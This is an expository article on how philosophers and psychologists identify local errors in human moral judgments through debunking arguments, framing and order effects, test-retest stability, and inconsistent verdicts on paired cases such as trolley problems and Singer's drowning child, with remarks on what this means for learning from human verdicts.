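# Diagnosing local errors in human moral judgments from their causes and inconsistencies

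## What a local moral error is and how one could be shown

A local moral error is a fault in a particular moral judgment, or in a narrow class of moral judgments, rather than in moral judgment as a whole. People find such errors in one another, and in their own past opinions, without a complete theory of right and wrong. Philosophers and psychologists have tried to turn this practice into methods with explicit premises and experimental support. Machine-learning researchers also face the problem of finding such errors, because they train many AI models on human verdicts about which of two answers or actions is better, and some of those verdicts are bound to be faulty.

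A critic can try to show a local moral error in three ways. The first is to show that the judgment responds to something that makes no moral difference. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, mentions a doting mother who admires whatever her son does and would have admired the opposite. The second is to show that the judgment rests on a false belief about the facts. Regina Rini, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science*, imagines a demolition chief who is about to bring down an old factory when a crew member sees a heat signature on the thermal monitor, which means someone is probably inside. The chief's error came from missing that fact rather than from bad values. The third is to show that the judgment conflicts with something else the person believes. Kumar and May (2019), in *How to Debunk Moral Beliefs*, describe a man named Frank who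 condemns dog fighting but not factory farming, and whose friend tells him that the farms inflict similar harms on animals. Unless Frank can point to a difference that matters, he has to give up one of the two opinions.

### Judgments as instrument readings

Moral philosophers commonly use judgments about cases as data. Someone proposes a principle, and an opponent looks for a case in which it implies an answer that seems plainly wrong. The defender can say that the opponent has misapplied the principle, amend it, accept the unwelcome answer, or try to explain the opposing judgment away as a product of confusion. A defender who takes the last option is alleging a local error. Philosophers who could allege such errors at will could rescue any principle, so it matters what is needed to show that an error has occurred.

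Rini compares moral judgment to laboratory measurement. Scientists stop trusting an instrument's readings, and the theories that depend on them, if the readings shift with conditions unrelated to the quantity being measured. In ethics, the instrument is the human mind's ability to understand situations and apply moral concepts to them. People make predictable mistakes in arithmetic and repeatedly fall for the same optical illusions, so it would be surprising if their moral judgments were free of similar errors.

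The comparison fits most naturally with moral naturalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006) defines this as the view that moral facts are natural facts, which do not depend on anyone's beliefs or attitudes and which people can investigate by broadly scientific methods. Defenders of one version, Cornell realism, liken goodness to health. Nobody sees health directly, so a doctor infers it from its usual causes, such as food and water, and its usual effects, such as energy and long life. Rosy cheeks are a sign of health, but some healthy people lack them and some sick people have them. Cornell realists think investigators can learn about goodness in the same indirect way. They also hold that a moral word refers to whatever property causally regulates people's use of it. If that is right, people's moral judgments are also signs of goodness, informative but fallible.

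A learner, meaning any person or system that uses human moral judgments as evidence of what is right or wrong, would then have to decide which judgments to discount. On this theory of meaning, one person can be mistaken because their use of "wrong" has drifted away from the property that regulates the word in the wider community. It is much harder to say that the whole community is mistaken, because the theory implies that the statement "this kind of act regulates our use of 'wrong', but nothing is wrong with it" contradicts itself. Critics of Cornell realism reply that the statement is coherent, and they count this against the theory.

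Moral error does not require moral realism, the view that there are moral facts independent of attitudes. Constructivists, relativists and expressivists deny such facts but can still call a judgment mistaken, for instance when the person who made it would abandon it after learning more and reflecting on their other beliefs. Rini describes one such conception of error, on which a moral belief is bad if it fits poorly with the believer's other commitments. Kumar and May think any plausible account of what morality is will allow for error and groundless belief.

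Kahane argues that objecting to a belief because it came from a process that does not track the moral truth seems to presuppose that there is a moral truth to track. On this view, evolutionary explanations of moral beliefs should not trouble someone who thinks that values have their source in human concerns. Vavova disagrees in *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision*, where she restates the evolutionary challenge without assuming realism. Her version assumes only that there is more to morality than what helps people survive and reproduce. Whichever of them is right about evolution, Kahane's argument has less force against more modest diagnoses, because an anti-realist whose standard is the person's own considered view can object to a judgment that changes with something the person would reject as a reason.

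### Local and global challenges

Some arguments challenge all human moral beliefs at once. The philosophers Richard Joyce and Sharon Street have each argued that natural selection shaped these beliefs for reproductive success, not accuracy. Joyce concludes that people have no grounds for their moral beliefs. Street finds that conclusion too implausible to accept, and instead rejects the assumption that moral facts are independent of people's attitudes. If Joyce is right, a learner who starts from human judgments has no usable evidence. A local challenge leaves most of the evidence intact, and the learner can use it to correct the faulty part.

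Kumar and May argue that sweeping challenges to moral judgments tend to fail because they need a process that both has a substantial influence on most moral judgments and is plainly a bad guide. Processes such as evolution and emotion influence most moral judgments but are not plainly bad guides in all of them, while a process that is plainly a bad guide, such as a passing feeling of disgust, influences most judgments only slightly. Kumar and May therefore recommend challenging narrower sets of judgments.

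Kahane doubts that critics can always discredit only the beliefs they target. A philosopher who uses natural selection to discredit a few beliefs must claim that selection does not track moral truth, and that claim could also discredit many other beliefs, perhaps including the philosopher's own. This problem is serious for diagnoses that cite evolution but smaller for those that cite a mother's fondness for her son, because that fondness explains few moral beliefs.

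### False, unsupported, or one of two

Vavova uses "mistaken" for beliefs that are false, beliefs that people hold for the wrong reasons, and beliefs that do not cohere. A learner has to distinguish these because they need different corrections.

Sometimes a diagnosis establishes that a judgment is false. Suppose someone really is in the factory, and it is wrong to press a trigger when doing so will kill an innocent person. Then the chief's judgment that it was all right to press the trigger was false, and a learner may record the opposite verdict. This conclusion depends on both the thermal monitor's evidence that someone is in the factory and the moral premise, which is so obvious in this case that nobody would bother to state it.

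More often the diagnosis shows only that a judgment is unsupported. Kahane's example is someone who decides whether to believe a proposition by flipping a coin. Once she realises this, she is not justified in keeping the belief, but it may still be true, so she ought to withhold judgment rather than believe the opposite. Both sides of a dispute may hold their views for similarly bad reasons. A learner should set such a judgment aside and not reverse it.

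A diagnosis can also show that at least one of two judgments is wrong without showing which. In a study of parole decisions that Kumar and May discuss, Shai Danziger and colleagues found that judges granted parole to roughly 65% of applicants after a meal and to almost none just before one. The figures are equally consistent with judges being too harsh when hungry, as popular accounts usually infer, and with their being too lenient after eating. If hunger causes the difference, it follows only that judges should not treat similar applicants differently because of it. This conclusion also assumes that the applicants before and after meals were alike on their merits. Kumar and May warn against resting such an argument on a single study, and would want laboratory and field experiments by different researchers to support the same conclusion. A learner can take from such a pair of verdicts the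 constraint that the two should match, but needs a further reason to prefer one to the other.

### Debunking arguments

Arguments that a judgment is unsupported because of how it was caused have a common name, debunking arguments. Outside philosophy, to debunk a claim usually means to prove it false, as when someone debunks astrology by checking its predictions. Here the word has the weaker sense: the target is a person's entitlement to the belief. Kumar and May give a general schema, which in slightly simplified form runs:

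1. The judgment rests mainly on process P.
2. P is defective, that is, a poor guide to what is right or wrong.
3. So the judgment is unjustified.

The opening premise needs the word "mainly" because every belief has some causes that have nothing to do with its truth. Kahane points out that Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a more gifted musician, but this does not discredit relativity. He also considers a suggestion that Karl Marx's ideas about alienation came from a painful skin disease. Even if the disease set Marx thinking, he may have gone on to find good reasons that sustained the belief. The argument works only if the defective process displaces any process that would have led the person to the truth.

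Experiments can test whether a moral judgment rests mainly on a particular process, but a statistically significant effect may not be enough to show that it does. For example, psychologists have reported that people seated at a dirty desk judge misdeeds more severely than people at a clean one. But a meta-analysis by Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin, which Kumar and May cite, found only a small effect of such incidental disgust on moral judgment, and no significant effect after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. Where disgust changed ratings at all, it tended to make them slightly harsher without turning approval into condemnation, which suggests that the judgments rested mainly on something else.

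The schema's other premise is moral rather than empirical. A debunking argument needs a relevance premise, which is a claim that a given factor does or does not matter morally. An experiment can show that hunger influences parole decisions, but it cannot show that hunger ought not to influence them without the further premise that a judge's hunger has no bearing on what a prisoner deserves. Rini stresses in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy that people are still making a moral judgment when they accept a claim like this one, even though they hardly have to think about it.

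Kumar and May use race as an example. Suppose psychologists traced certain beliefs about the guilt of Black defendants to unconscious racial bias. The finding would debunk those beliefs only when combined with the premise that race by itself has no bearing on guilt. Because the argument includes this premise, it doesn't derive a moral conclusion from psychological facts alone. But such an argument is persuasive only to the extent that its premise about relevance is more plausible than the judgment it challenges. This condition is easy to meet for race or hunger, but not for other factors.

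### Supervenience and the trolley cases

One moral principle seems to apply without any such decision about particular factors. This is supervenience, on which two cases cannot differ morally unless they differ in some non-moral respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* gives the example of a bank manager who wrongfully embezzles a client's money. It seems impossible for a second act to match his in the sum, the method, the customers' trust, what he did with the money and all the consequences, and yet be right. Philosophers disagree about whether to describe the facts that must match as natural, non-ethical or something else. On the version most useful for diagnosing errors, which concerns people's attitudes, anyone who believes that two cases are alike in all those underlying respects but still judges them morally different is making a mistake. A critic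 can apply this version without knowing which features of embezzlement make it wrong.

However, the principle does not apply to two cases that differ even slightly, as most of the interesting pairs do. In the best-known pair, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one case, Switch, a bystander can divert the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person who is stuck there. Many people judge that the bystander may do this. In the other, Footbridge, the bystander can save the five only by pushing a large man off a bridge onto the track, where his body will stop the trolley and he will die. Most people judge that this is wrong.

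In both cases one person dies and five live, so the two verdicts together look like evidence against any theory on which only outcomes matter. But the cases differ in how the person dies. The bystander in Footbridge pushes the victim and uses him as the means of stopping the trolley, while the death in Switch is a side effect of turning the trolley away. Supervenience therefore permits different verdicts. A critic who calls the pair of verdicts an error needs a relevance premise, that these features don't matter morally, and this time the premise is controversial. The psychologist and philosopher Joshua Greene relies on such a premise when he argues that people are reacting to features without moral significance.

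So the methods may differ a good deal in how much moral knowledge a critic needs to use them. Vavova argues that nobody can get evidence of being mistaken about a subject without assuming something about it. She also describes the opposite danger, which is relying on the very judgments in question. A patient whose optometrist warns her that her colour vision may be faulty cannot settle the matter by pointing at a chair and saying that it is blue and looks blue to her. A learner that has to discover moral facts from human judgments faces both problems. It needs some moral premises before it can discount any judgment, and if it takes them from the same human judgments, a critic can ask where those came from. We should therefore ask how much moral knowledge each method requires at the outset, and whether a learner could legitimately acquire it.

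## Judgments that change when the case stays the same

The simplest way to catch a local error is to give people the same case twice and see whether their verdict changes. An act cannot be both wrong and not wrong in the same circumstances, so if the verdict changes, at least one of the answers was mistaken. Such changes are presentation effects, which come from how or when someone presents a case. Experimenters have produced them by altering the order of the cases, the wording or people's mood, and some have found that verdicts change when they ask again a week later.

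### How the test works

In an early test, Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996, *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*) described Switch to some people as a choice to save five workmen and to others as a choice to kill one. Both groups knew that if the trolley was diverted, five people would live and one would die, but people were more likely to agree with diverting it when they read the "save" wording.

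An experimenter runs such a test by keeping the facts of the case the same, changing how it is presented, and comparing the verdicts. The verdicts can come from two groups who saw different versions, or from the same people responding to both. The experimenter then has to rule out that people learned something new about the case from the change, because new information can be a good reason to reach a different verdict.

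The test requires very little moral knowledge. It assumes only that the moral truth about a case does not vary with its presentation, so a critic can use it without knowing whether it is right to kill one person to save five, or whether it matters that the bystander uses the victim as a means. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, illustrates the assumption with a Scottish accent. Anyone who judges it wrong to turn the trolley must also judge it wrong when a Scot reads out the same story, and she thinks the choice between "save" and "kill" is no more relevant than the accent. The assumption also follows from supervenience, the principle that cases cannot differ morally unless they differ in some other way, provided that the wording is not one of the facts about the case. Because it requires so little moral knowledge, the test is attractive for a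 learner that starts with few moral beliefs, although one can ask whether the assumption about presentation is itself a moral one.

It can be hard to tell whether the facts have stayed the same. In an experiment by Thomas Nadelhoffer and Adam Feltz, 65% of people said it was permissible to turn the trolley when the story was about "you", and 90% when it was about "John". Some philosophers count this difference as a presentation effect. Demaree-Cotton doubts it, because readers know a good deal about their own motives and abilities and nothing about John's, and some of that knowledge could matter morally.

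The problem is worse outside the laboratory. In the parole study by Danziger and colleagues, success rates fell between one meal and the next, but no judge ruled on the same prisoner both before and after eating, so the comparison depends on similar prisoners coming up at both times. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard objected in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions* (2011) that the order of cases was not random. Prisoners without a lawyer, who tend to lose, usually came last before a break. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained when they accounted for legal representation. Andreas Glöckner then used simulations in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* (2016) to show that part of the fall could occur even if hunger had no effect on judges. Favourable rulings take longer than refusals, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before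 a break will mostly hear cases then that end in refusal. Hunger may still have some influence, but the study is weak evidence that any particular prisoner would have got a different ruling an hour earlier.

### Order

Judith Jarvis Thomson used a case called Loop to question the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse to kill someone as a means than as a side effect. In Loop, the side track loops back to the main track, so a diverted trolley would still reach the five unless it hit the one person on the loop and stopped. The bystander needs the victim's body, as in Footbridge, but only has to turn the trolley, as in Switch. In *Putting the Trolley in Order*, Liao, Wiegmann and colleagues (2011) found that 56% of people who had just read Footbridge disagreed that it was permissible to divert the trolley in Loop, compared with 34% of those who had just read Switch. Since the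 majority view depends on the preceding story, Liao and colleagues conclude that philosophers cannot treat intuitions about Loop as straightforward evidence.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether professionals do better in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant rated Switch and one other trolley case, in random order, from 1 (extremely morally good) through 4 (neither) to 7 (extremely morally bad). The other case was either Push, a version of Footbridge, or Drop, in which the agent pulls a lever to drop someone into the trolley's path. Switch's average rating was 3.2 (mildly good) when it came first and 4.2 (slightly bad) when it came second. Push's average changed much less, from 5.5 when it came first to 5.2 when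 it came second. Participants were also more likely to give Push and Switch the same rating when Push came first (45%) than when Switch did (24%).

Philosophers shifted about as much as everyone else. Half of the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long, but the order effect was no smaller. It was also no smaller among philosophers who claimed expertise on trolley problems or said they had held a stable opinion beforehand. Among professors specialising in ethics, 26% rated their two cases equally when Switch came first, compared with 56% when it came second.

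Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012), in *Order effects in moral judgment*, argue that the order of cases affects only judgments about acts that people normally find acceptable, and only when an unacceptable act comes immediately before. *Sacrificing objects instead of persons* describes two explanations for this pattern. The first is that the thought of pushing someone to his death sets off an emotional reaction that carries over into Switch. Alex Wiegmann and Michael Waldmann proposed the second, which is that people carry over their causal understanding of one case to the next, and this changes their view of the next case if its causal structure can be understood in more than one way.

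Another, more flattering explanation is that people learn from the earlier case. Someone who has just rejected pushing a man off a bridge may notice, when she reads Switch, that turning the trolley also kills a person who was in no danger. Her harsher verdict would then be a response to a real feature of Switch. The people who read Switch first would be the ones making a mistake, because they overlooked that feature.

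Schwitzgebel and Cushman's results make learning unlikely as a general explanation. About 77% of their philosophers already knew the trolley problem and so had little to learn from meeting Footbridge again, yet their judgments shifted at least as much as those of the other philosophers. Learning should also bring people to agreement once they have read both cases, but in an earlier study by the same researchers, disagreement remained. After judging a series of cases, 62% of the philosophers who saw the side-effect cases first endorsed the doctrine of double effect, compared with 46% of those who first saw the cases of killing as a means. The later study did not reproduce this difference (59% and 62%), so the evidence against learning comes mainly from the experts' verdicts on particular cases.

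Sometimes learning is a better explanation for a changed judgment. *Moral preference reversals* reports six studies, with 719 participants, that included a comparison between directly killing one person to save many and indirectly killing one person to save a few. People who rated the acts separately thought the direct killing was worse, but people who saw them side by side thought the indirect killing was worse. A side-by-side comparison makes it easier to see how many lives are at stake, so the reversal may show that people who rated the acts separately were missing something relevant. It does not show that people were responding to something irrelevant.

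### Wording and mood

In the best-known wording experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. The first would save 200 people for certain. The second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first programme. Another group read that 400 people would die under the first programme, which is the same outcome, and only 22% chose it.

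McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, pooled 146 experiments of this type, with 49,564 participants. They measured the effect with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages in units of standard deviation. Where separate groups saw the two wordings, *d* was 0.50, a medium-sized effect. But there were fewer small experiments with weak results than expected, which suggests that many had gone unpublished. When McDonald and colleagues added estimated results for the missing experiments, *d* fell to 0.22. At that size, about 59% of one group would score above the other group's average, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

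More than four-fifths of the pooled estimates came from the disease problem or variants of it, so the average may not apply to moral judgments in general. In addition, Tversky and Kahneman's original version asks people which programme they would favour, and Demaree-Cotton leaves it out of her survey because a preference is not the same as a judgment about right and wrong.

Another objection is that the two wordings may not mean the same thing. The psychologist David Mandel has argued that people naturally read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". On that reading, people could reasonably prefer the safe programme under the first wording and the gamble under the second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman, who included similar problems in their study, think this does not explain their results. Among philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when the options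 were about deaths and 32% when they were about people saved, although many must have known that the numbers were meant to be exact. Preferences also moved closer to an even split when a problem followed one with the opposite wording. If people were responding only to what the words meant, the order should not have mattered.

The evidence on mood is more doubtful. Landy and Goodwin found no significant effect of incidental disgust after correcting for publication bias. A newer meta-analysis, *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality* (Salvo, Ottaviani and Mancini, 2025), combined 101 results and found that inducing disgust intensified moral judgments by 0.40 standard deviations. Such averages are vulnerable to publication bias, so the larger figure does not settle the matter. Even if it is right, disgust may intensify a judgment without reversing it. In Kumar and May's example, one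 group rates an act at 5 on a 100-point scale of wrongness and a disgusted group rates it at 15, so both groups think there is little wrong with it.

### Asking again later

People can also contradict their own earlier judgments when a case and its presentation stay almost the same. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people the same six dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart. Each person saw the dilemmas in the same order both times, with only the characters' names changed to make the stories harder to recognise. On the average dilemma, 49% of people changed their rating on a seven-point scale, and 14% crossed the midpoint. These reversals averaged 3.6 points, more than half the length of the scale. Slightly more than half of the participants reversed at least one verdict, but only about 5% reversed three or more.

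They then brought 241 of the participants back for a third round to check whether people had changed their minds for a reason. People who had changed a rating once were more likely to change it again, whereas someone who had found a good reason would probably have kept the new rating. Only about 19% of the reversals came from people who said they had changed their mind after thinking about the dilemmas or discussing them. People do not always know why they changed their minds, and some may have answered carelessly, so these results do not rule out learning altogether. Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, found that people's agreement with general moral statements was about as stable as their judgments about dilemmas, so the instability is not limited to trolley-style cases.

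People's moral judgments are much more stable in some cases than in others. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain and how long they had been waiting. Participants saw six of the pairs repeatedly over ten sessions in two weeks. In the larger of two studies, which analyzed 52 participants, people made their usual choice at least 99% of the time for the three pairs on which almost everyone agreed, and 86% to 88% of the time for three pairs that divided participants. (The lowest possible figure is 50%, since the usual choice is whichever one a person made more often.) People took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice, so haste does not seem to explain the departures.

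Boerstler and colleagues suspected that the unstable cases were close calls. They estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature, added up the weights to give each patient a priority score, and modelled the choice as

log(P(A) / P(B)) = score(A) − score(B),

where P(A) and P(B) are the probabilities of choosing each patient. When the scores are equal, the model predicts a coin flip. For the divisive pairs, people were indeed more stable when their scores for the two patients were further apart (a correlation of 0.43). Part of this correlation may come from the method, since the researchers estimated the weights from all of a person's choices, and someone who keeps switching between two patients will tend to end up with similar scores for them.

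If these are close calls, some of the changes may not be errors. A person who thinks two patients have equal claims, but must pick between them, can choose one on Monday and the other on Tuesday without contradicting herself. She would be mistaken only if she believed each time that the patient she chose had the stronger claim. A learner that records only the choices cannot tell these possibilities apart, so it should let people say that the claims are equal. It should also ask each question more than once. Boerstler and colleagues point out that researchers who build AI tools from such surveys almost never do this.

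### How many judgments depend on presentation?

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argues against moral intuitionism, the view that some moral judgments are justified without support from any other belief. His argument rests on framing effects, his term for changes in judgment due to wording, order and context. He argues that moral intuitions are unreliable when framing affects them, that framing affects them in many circumstances, and that people ought to know this. He concludes that intuitions need independent confirmation in those circumstances. He does not conclude that all moral beliefs are unjustified, but Kumar and May point out that his argument could lead to that conclusion. If all moral reasoning has to start from intuitions, it is hard to see where the independent confirmation would come from.

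Demaree-Cotton replies that showing that framing has an effect isn't enough to discredit moral judgments, just as occasional errors don't make eyesight worthless. She argues that the important figure is the probability that a given person would have judged differently under the other frame, which she estimates by subtracting one group's percentage from the other's. In the Loop experiment, 56% minus 34% is 22%, so about 78% of people would have given the same answer either way. She repeated the calculation for every suitable result she could find, most of them order effects. Among the results that showed a significant effect, an average of about 80% of judgments would have stayed the same. Sinnott-Armstrong had said that a belief is unjustified if its chance of being wrong is as high as 45%. Demaree-Cotton thinks 80% is probably high enough for a belief to count as justified until someone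 produces a reason against it.

McDonald and colleagues correctly object that a difference between two groups does not give the chance that a randomly chosen person's judgment depends on the frame. Suppose a share *a* of people would condemn an act under one frame and a share *b* under the other. If some people shift one way and others the opposite way, the shifts partly cancel out, so the difference between *a* and *b* gives only the minimum share who change. The maximum is *a* + *b* or 2 − *a* − *b*, whichever is smaller. For Loop, the share who would change could be anywhere from 22% to 90%. The top of that range is unlikely because it would require many people to shift against the average direction. Still, these results allow at most 80% stability, and the true figure may be lower.

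To find out whether framing changes an individual's moral judgment, researchers have to show both versions of a case to the same people. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) did this for four types of framing effect in *Moral framing effects within subjects* and concluded that the results strengthen the case that some moral judgments are unreliable.

The share of judgments that change is also different from the share that are wrong. A person whose yes-or-no verdict depends on the frame is right under one frame and wrong under the other. If 20% of people are like this, the error rate averaged across the two frames is at least 10%. The other 80% give the same answer under both frames, but that answer could be wrong, and a test that varies only the presentation can't detect this.

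### The debunker's dilemma

Kumar and May's objection to sweeping challenges, which they call the debunker's dilemma, is that plainly defective influences on moral judgment tend to be weak, while strong ones are not plainly defective. They apply it to Sinnott-Armstrong's argument. The order of the cases is a plainly defective guide to right and wrong, but they say that in most of the studies Sinnott-Armstrong cites, it does not move the average answer from one side of the scale to the other. Intentions and outcomes have much larger effects. For example, people overwhelmingly condemn deliberate harm and excuse accidents, which is hardly a defect. Disgust at the act itself, unlike disgust at a bad smell in the room, may also have a large effect, but it can carry information about what is wrong with the act.

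The dilemma is a generalisation from experiments, and it has exceptions. Whether a disaster plan mentions deaths or survivors is morally irrelevant on most accounts, but it changed the majority's choice even among philosophers. Seeing Footbridge first moved the average rating of Switch across the midpoint. Kumar and May can accept this, since they allow that framing may be decisive for unconfident judgments about tricky dilemmas. They know of no evidence that wording or order would lead anyone to approve of poisoning an innocent co-worker. In the kidney study, too, almost all the instability was in the cases that divided people. But unconfident judgments about hard cases matter a good deal to moral philosophers, who often use such cases to choose between theories with the same implications for easy ones.

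Small effects may matter too. In *Reliable but not home free?*, Andow argues that even if framing rarely changes which intuitions people have, it changes how strong they are, and that this alone is a problem for philosophers who rely on intuitions. When two intuitions conflict, a weak influence can determine which judgment a person reaches. Several weak influences might also add up, though Joshua May replies in his book *Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind* that small appropriate influences can add up in the same way.

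Demaree-Cotton, in *Analyzing debunking arguments in moral psychology*, raises a different objection, which also applies to her own earlier paper. She now rejects an assumption she had shared with May and Sinnott-Armstrong, that a defective process must have produced a belief if the belief would have been different without some irrelevant factor. In her example, an experimenter makes her angry and then asks her to judge a story about someone's behaviour. The anger makes morality feel important, so she reads carefully, considers whether there is a victim and whether the victim suffers an injustice, and concludes that the character acted wrongly. If the experimenter had made her cheerful instead, she would have daydreamed about the weekend and absent-mindedly decided that the behaviour was fine. Her verdict depends on her mood, which has nothing to do with the story, but she reached it by attending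 carefully to the evidence, and it is not unjustified just because she might have been careless.

The example is hypothetical, and Demaree-Cotton does not claim that anger usually works this way. She argues that a critic has to show how the irrelevant factor produces the judgment, and even a large experimental effect does not show that. This makes debunking harder, but the basic test still works. The person's angry and cheerful verdicts cannot both be true, so a learner that had both would know that one was false. If it also knew how the person had reached each verdict, it would have a reason to keep the angry one.

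## Like cases judged differently because of a feature that should not matter

A critic who changes only how a case is presented doesn't need a view about which of its features matter morally. But most charges of inconsistency compare two cases that actually differ, such as dog fighting and factory farming. The critic then also needs a relevance premise, which says that the difference between the cases does not matter morally.

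### The argument from paired cases

Kumar and May give the argument a standard form, in which S is a person and D is a difference between two similar cases:

1. D is the main basis for S's different moral beliefs about the two cases.
2. D is a morally irrelevant difference.
3. So S is unjustified in holding one or both of the beliefs.

Suppose Frank learns that he condemns dog fighting but not factory farming only because he is familiar with dogs but not farm animals. Familiarity doesn't affect how bad it is to hurt an animal, so he has been judging the two practices differently for no good reason. If he keeps an opinion about them, he should condemn both or neither.

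Experiments suit this argument because a difference between two judgments is easier to explain than either judgment alone. Frank's disapproval of dog fighting probably has many causes, including the dogs' suffering, the spectators' cruelty and his upbringing, and a psychologist would struggle to show which is the main one. But causes that also apply to a second case can't explain why he judges it differently. An experimenter can therefore change a single feature of a case and see whether the verdict changes. If it does, that feature explains the difference, even if it contributes little to either verdict. People are bad at finding such influences by introspection. Kumar and May point out that nobody could have predicted by reflection alone how pervasive unconscious racial and gender biases are.

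A critic who compares two cases also needs a narrower moral premise than one who attacks a whole class of judgments, because the critic only has to defend the claim that one difference between the cases does not matter. In *Selective Debunking Arguments, Folk Psychology, and Empirical Moral Psychology*, Kelly argues that because disgust evolved to protect people from poisons and parasites, it produces many false alarms and brings fears of contamination into social matters where there is no risk of it. He concludes that disgust never justifies a moral judgment, although people may have other good grounds for judgments that come with it. His argument requires the premise that disgust is "problematic" in a relevant way, but he admits that he does not know how to define this word, and he suspects that critics will have to assess each psychological mechanism separately.

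People sometimes judge like cases differently because of a feature that they themselves think should not matter. Cushman and Greene (2011) observe that moral intuitions depend partly on whether someone uses direct physical force on a victim, although people tend to regard this as morally irrelevant. Greene (2016) therefore thinks psychology can reveal tensions among moral beliefs that people already hold. A learner could look for such tensions by collecting people's verdicts about cases and separately asking them which features ought to matter. It would still have to decide how far to trust what people say about the features.

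### Which verdict should change?

The utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer made the best-known argument of this type in his 1972 essay *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*. If you walk past a child drowning in a shallow pond, you ought to wade in and pull the child out. In Greene's version (*Deep Pragmatism*, 2013), the rescue ruins clothes worth $500 or $1,000, and almost everybody thinks you would be a monster to refuse. Yet most people think that giving the same sum to save a child in the Horn of Africa would be nice but not obligatory. Singer held that it makes no moral difference whether the child is ten yards or ten thousand miles away.

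If the two verdicts rest mainly on distance, and distance is irrelevant, people should treat the two children alike. They could accept a duty to both or deny a duty to either. As with the parole rulings before and after meals, the inconsistency alone does not show which verdict is wrong. To establish a duty to both, Singer must also claim that people must save the drowning child, and that this is more plausible than the claim that they may ignore the distant one. Kumar and May call this an assessment of comparative confidence.

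Comparative confidence affects which of two conflicting judgments a person should revise. Suppose a woman is 99% confident that she must save the drowning child and 80% confident that she has no duty to the distant one. She then becomes certain that the two answers must match. If her judgments are independent pieces of evidence, a duty in both cases has a weight of 0.99 × 0.20 = 0.198, and a duty in neither has a weight of 0.01 × 0.80 = 0.008. She should now be 0.198 / (0.198 + 0.008) = 96% confident that she has a duty in both cases, including to the distant child. If she had instead been 80% confident of the duty at the pond and 99% confident that she owed the distant child nothing, she should end up 96% confident that she had no duty in either case.

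Suppose she is also only 90% confident at first that distance is irrelevant. She believes that the two answers are unconnected if distance does matter, and she initially treats every remaining possibility as equally likely. Her conflicting verdicts are more likely if distance matters, so they are evidence that it does. Her confidence that distance is irrelevant falls to 79%, and her confidence in a duty to the distant child is 80% instead of 96%.

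The irrelevant factor may also make people more confident in one of the verdicts. Greene suggests that humans evolved to care about members of their own group, and that distant people do not arouse the same feelings. If he is right, nearness may partly explain why the duty to save the child in the pond seems so certain. Few people would reject that duty after learning this. But when the two verdicts are closer in plausibility, a learner should check what produced the stronger conviction before treating it as more accurate.

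The contrast between two verdicts can also lose its value as evidence before anyone decides which verdict to change. Philosophers often defend the doctrine of double effect on the grounds that it fits people's different verdicts on Switch and Footbridge. If people distinguish these cases because of something irrelevant, the contrast does not support the doctrine, whatever the right verdicts are. Kumar and May note that psychologists still disagree about whether people do this.

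### Is it really distance?

The pond and the famine differ in many ways besides distance. The child in the pond is a single victim with a single potential rescuer, while a famine has many of both. The rescuer at the pond can also see whether the rescue worked, but a donor has to trust a charity. Jay Musen, a Harvard undergraduate, tried to isolate the effect of distance in a thesis supervised by Greene.

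One group in Musen's study imagined being on holiday in a poor country when a typhoon devastated the coast below their hillside cottage. They could not travel down to the coast, but they could give money to a relief effort already under way. Another group imagined being at home while a friend staying in the cottage showed them the destruction by live video. According to Greene, more than 60% of the first group thought they had an obligation to help. *The Economics of Morality* (2015), a blog post from Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their income to charity, reports that this was twice the share in the second group. The post attributes the result to distance and argues that distance should not matter, since it would be very odd to ask someone collecting for starving children how far away the children were.

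Musen's two stories match much better than Singer's, but they still differ in a few ways besides distance. The person in the cottage sees the disaster directly and is a guest in the country, while the person at home sees it on a screen and knows that a friend is already there. Any of these differences might weaken the sense of obligation.

People who are near a victim often have more direct information, belong to the same group and are better able to help. In five experiments reported in *Deconfounding Distance Effects in Judgments of Moral Obligation* (2013), the psychologists Jonas Nagel and Michael Waldmann isolated distance from such factors and found that it had no influence on judgments of obligation. Because a failure to find an effect can simply mean that a study was too small, they also used Bayesian statistics, which can measure how strongly the data support there being no effect.

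In *On Having Very Long Arms* (2016), Nagel and Waldmann kept the helper far from the victims and varied whether the means of helping were near them. People thought the obligation to help was stronger when the means were near. After pooling 20 experiments, Nagel and Waldmann concluded that this was partly because people inferred that nearby means would work better and that the helper was more personally involved.

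The philosopher Frances Kamm thinks that nearness explains some of these intuitions. She compares two cases in which only one person can save a drowning child, by putting money into a machine that operates rescue equipment. The child is near in one case and far away in the other. Kamm argues that people have a stronger intuition of duty towards the nearer child even when the need is equally salient in both cases. She therefore accepts the empirical premise of the argument against these verdicts, that distance influences them, but rejects the moral premise because she thinks distance can matter morally. Nagel and Waldmann's results cast doubt on the empirical premise.

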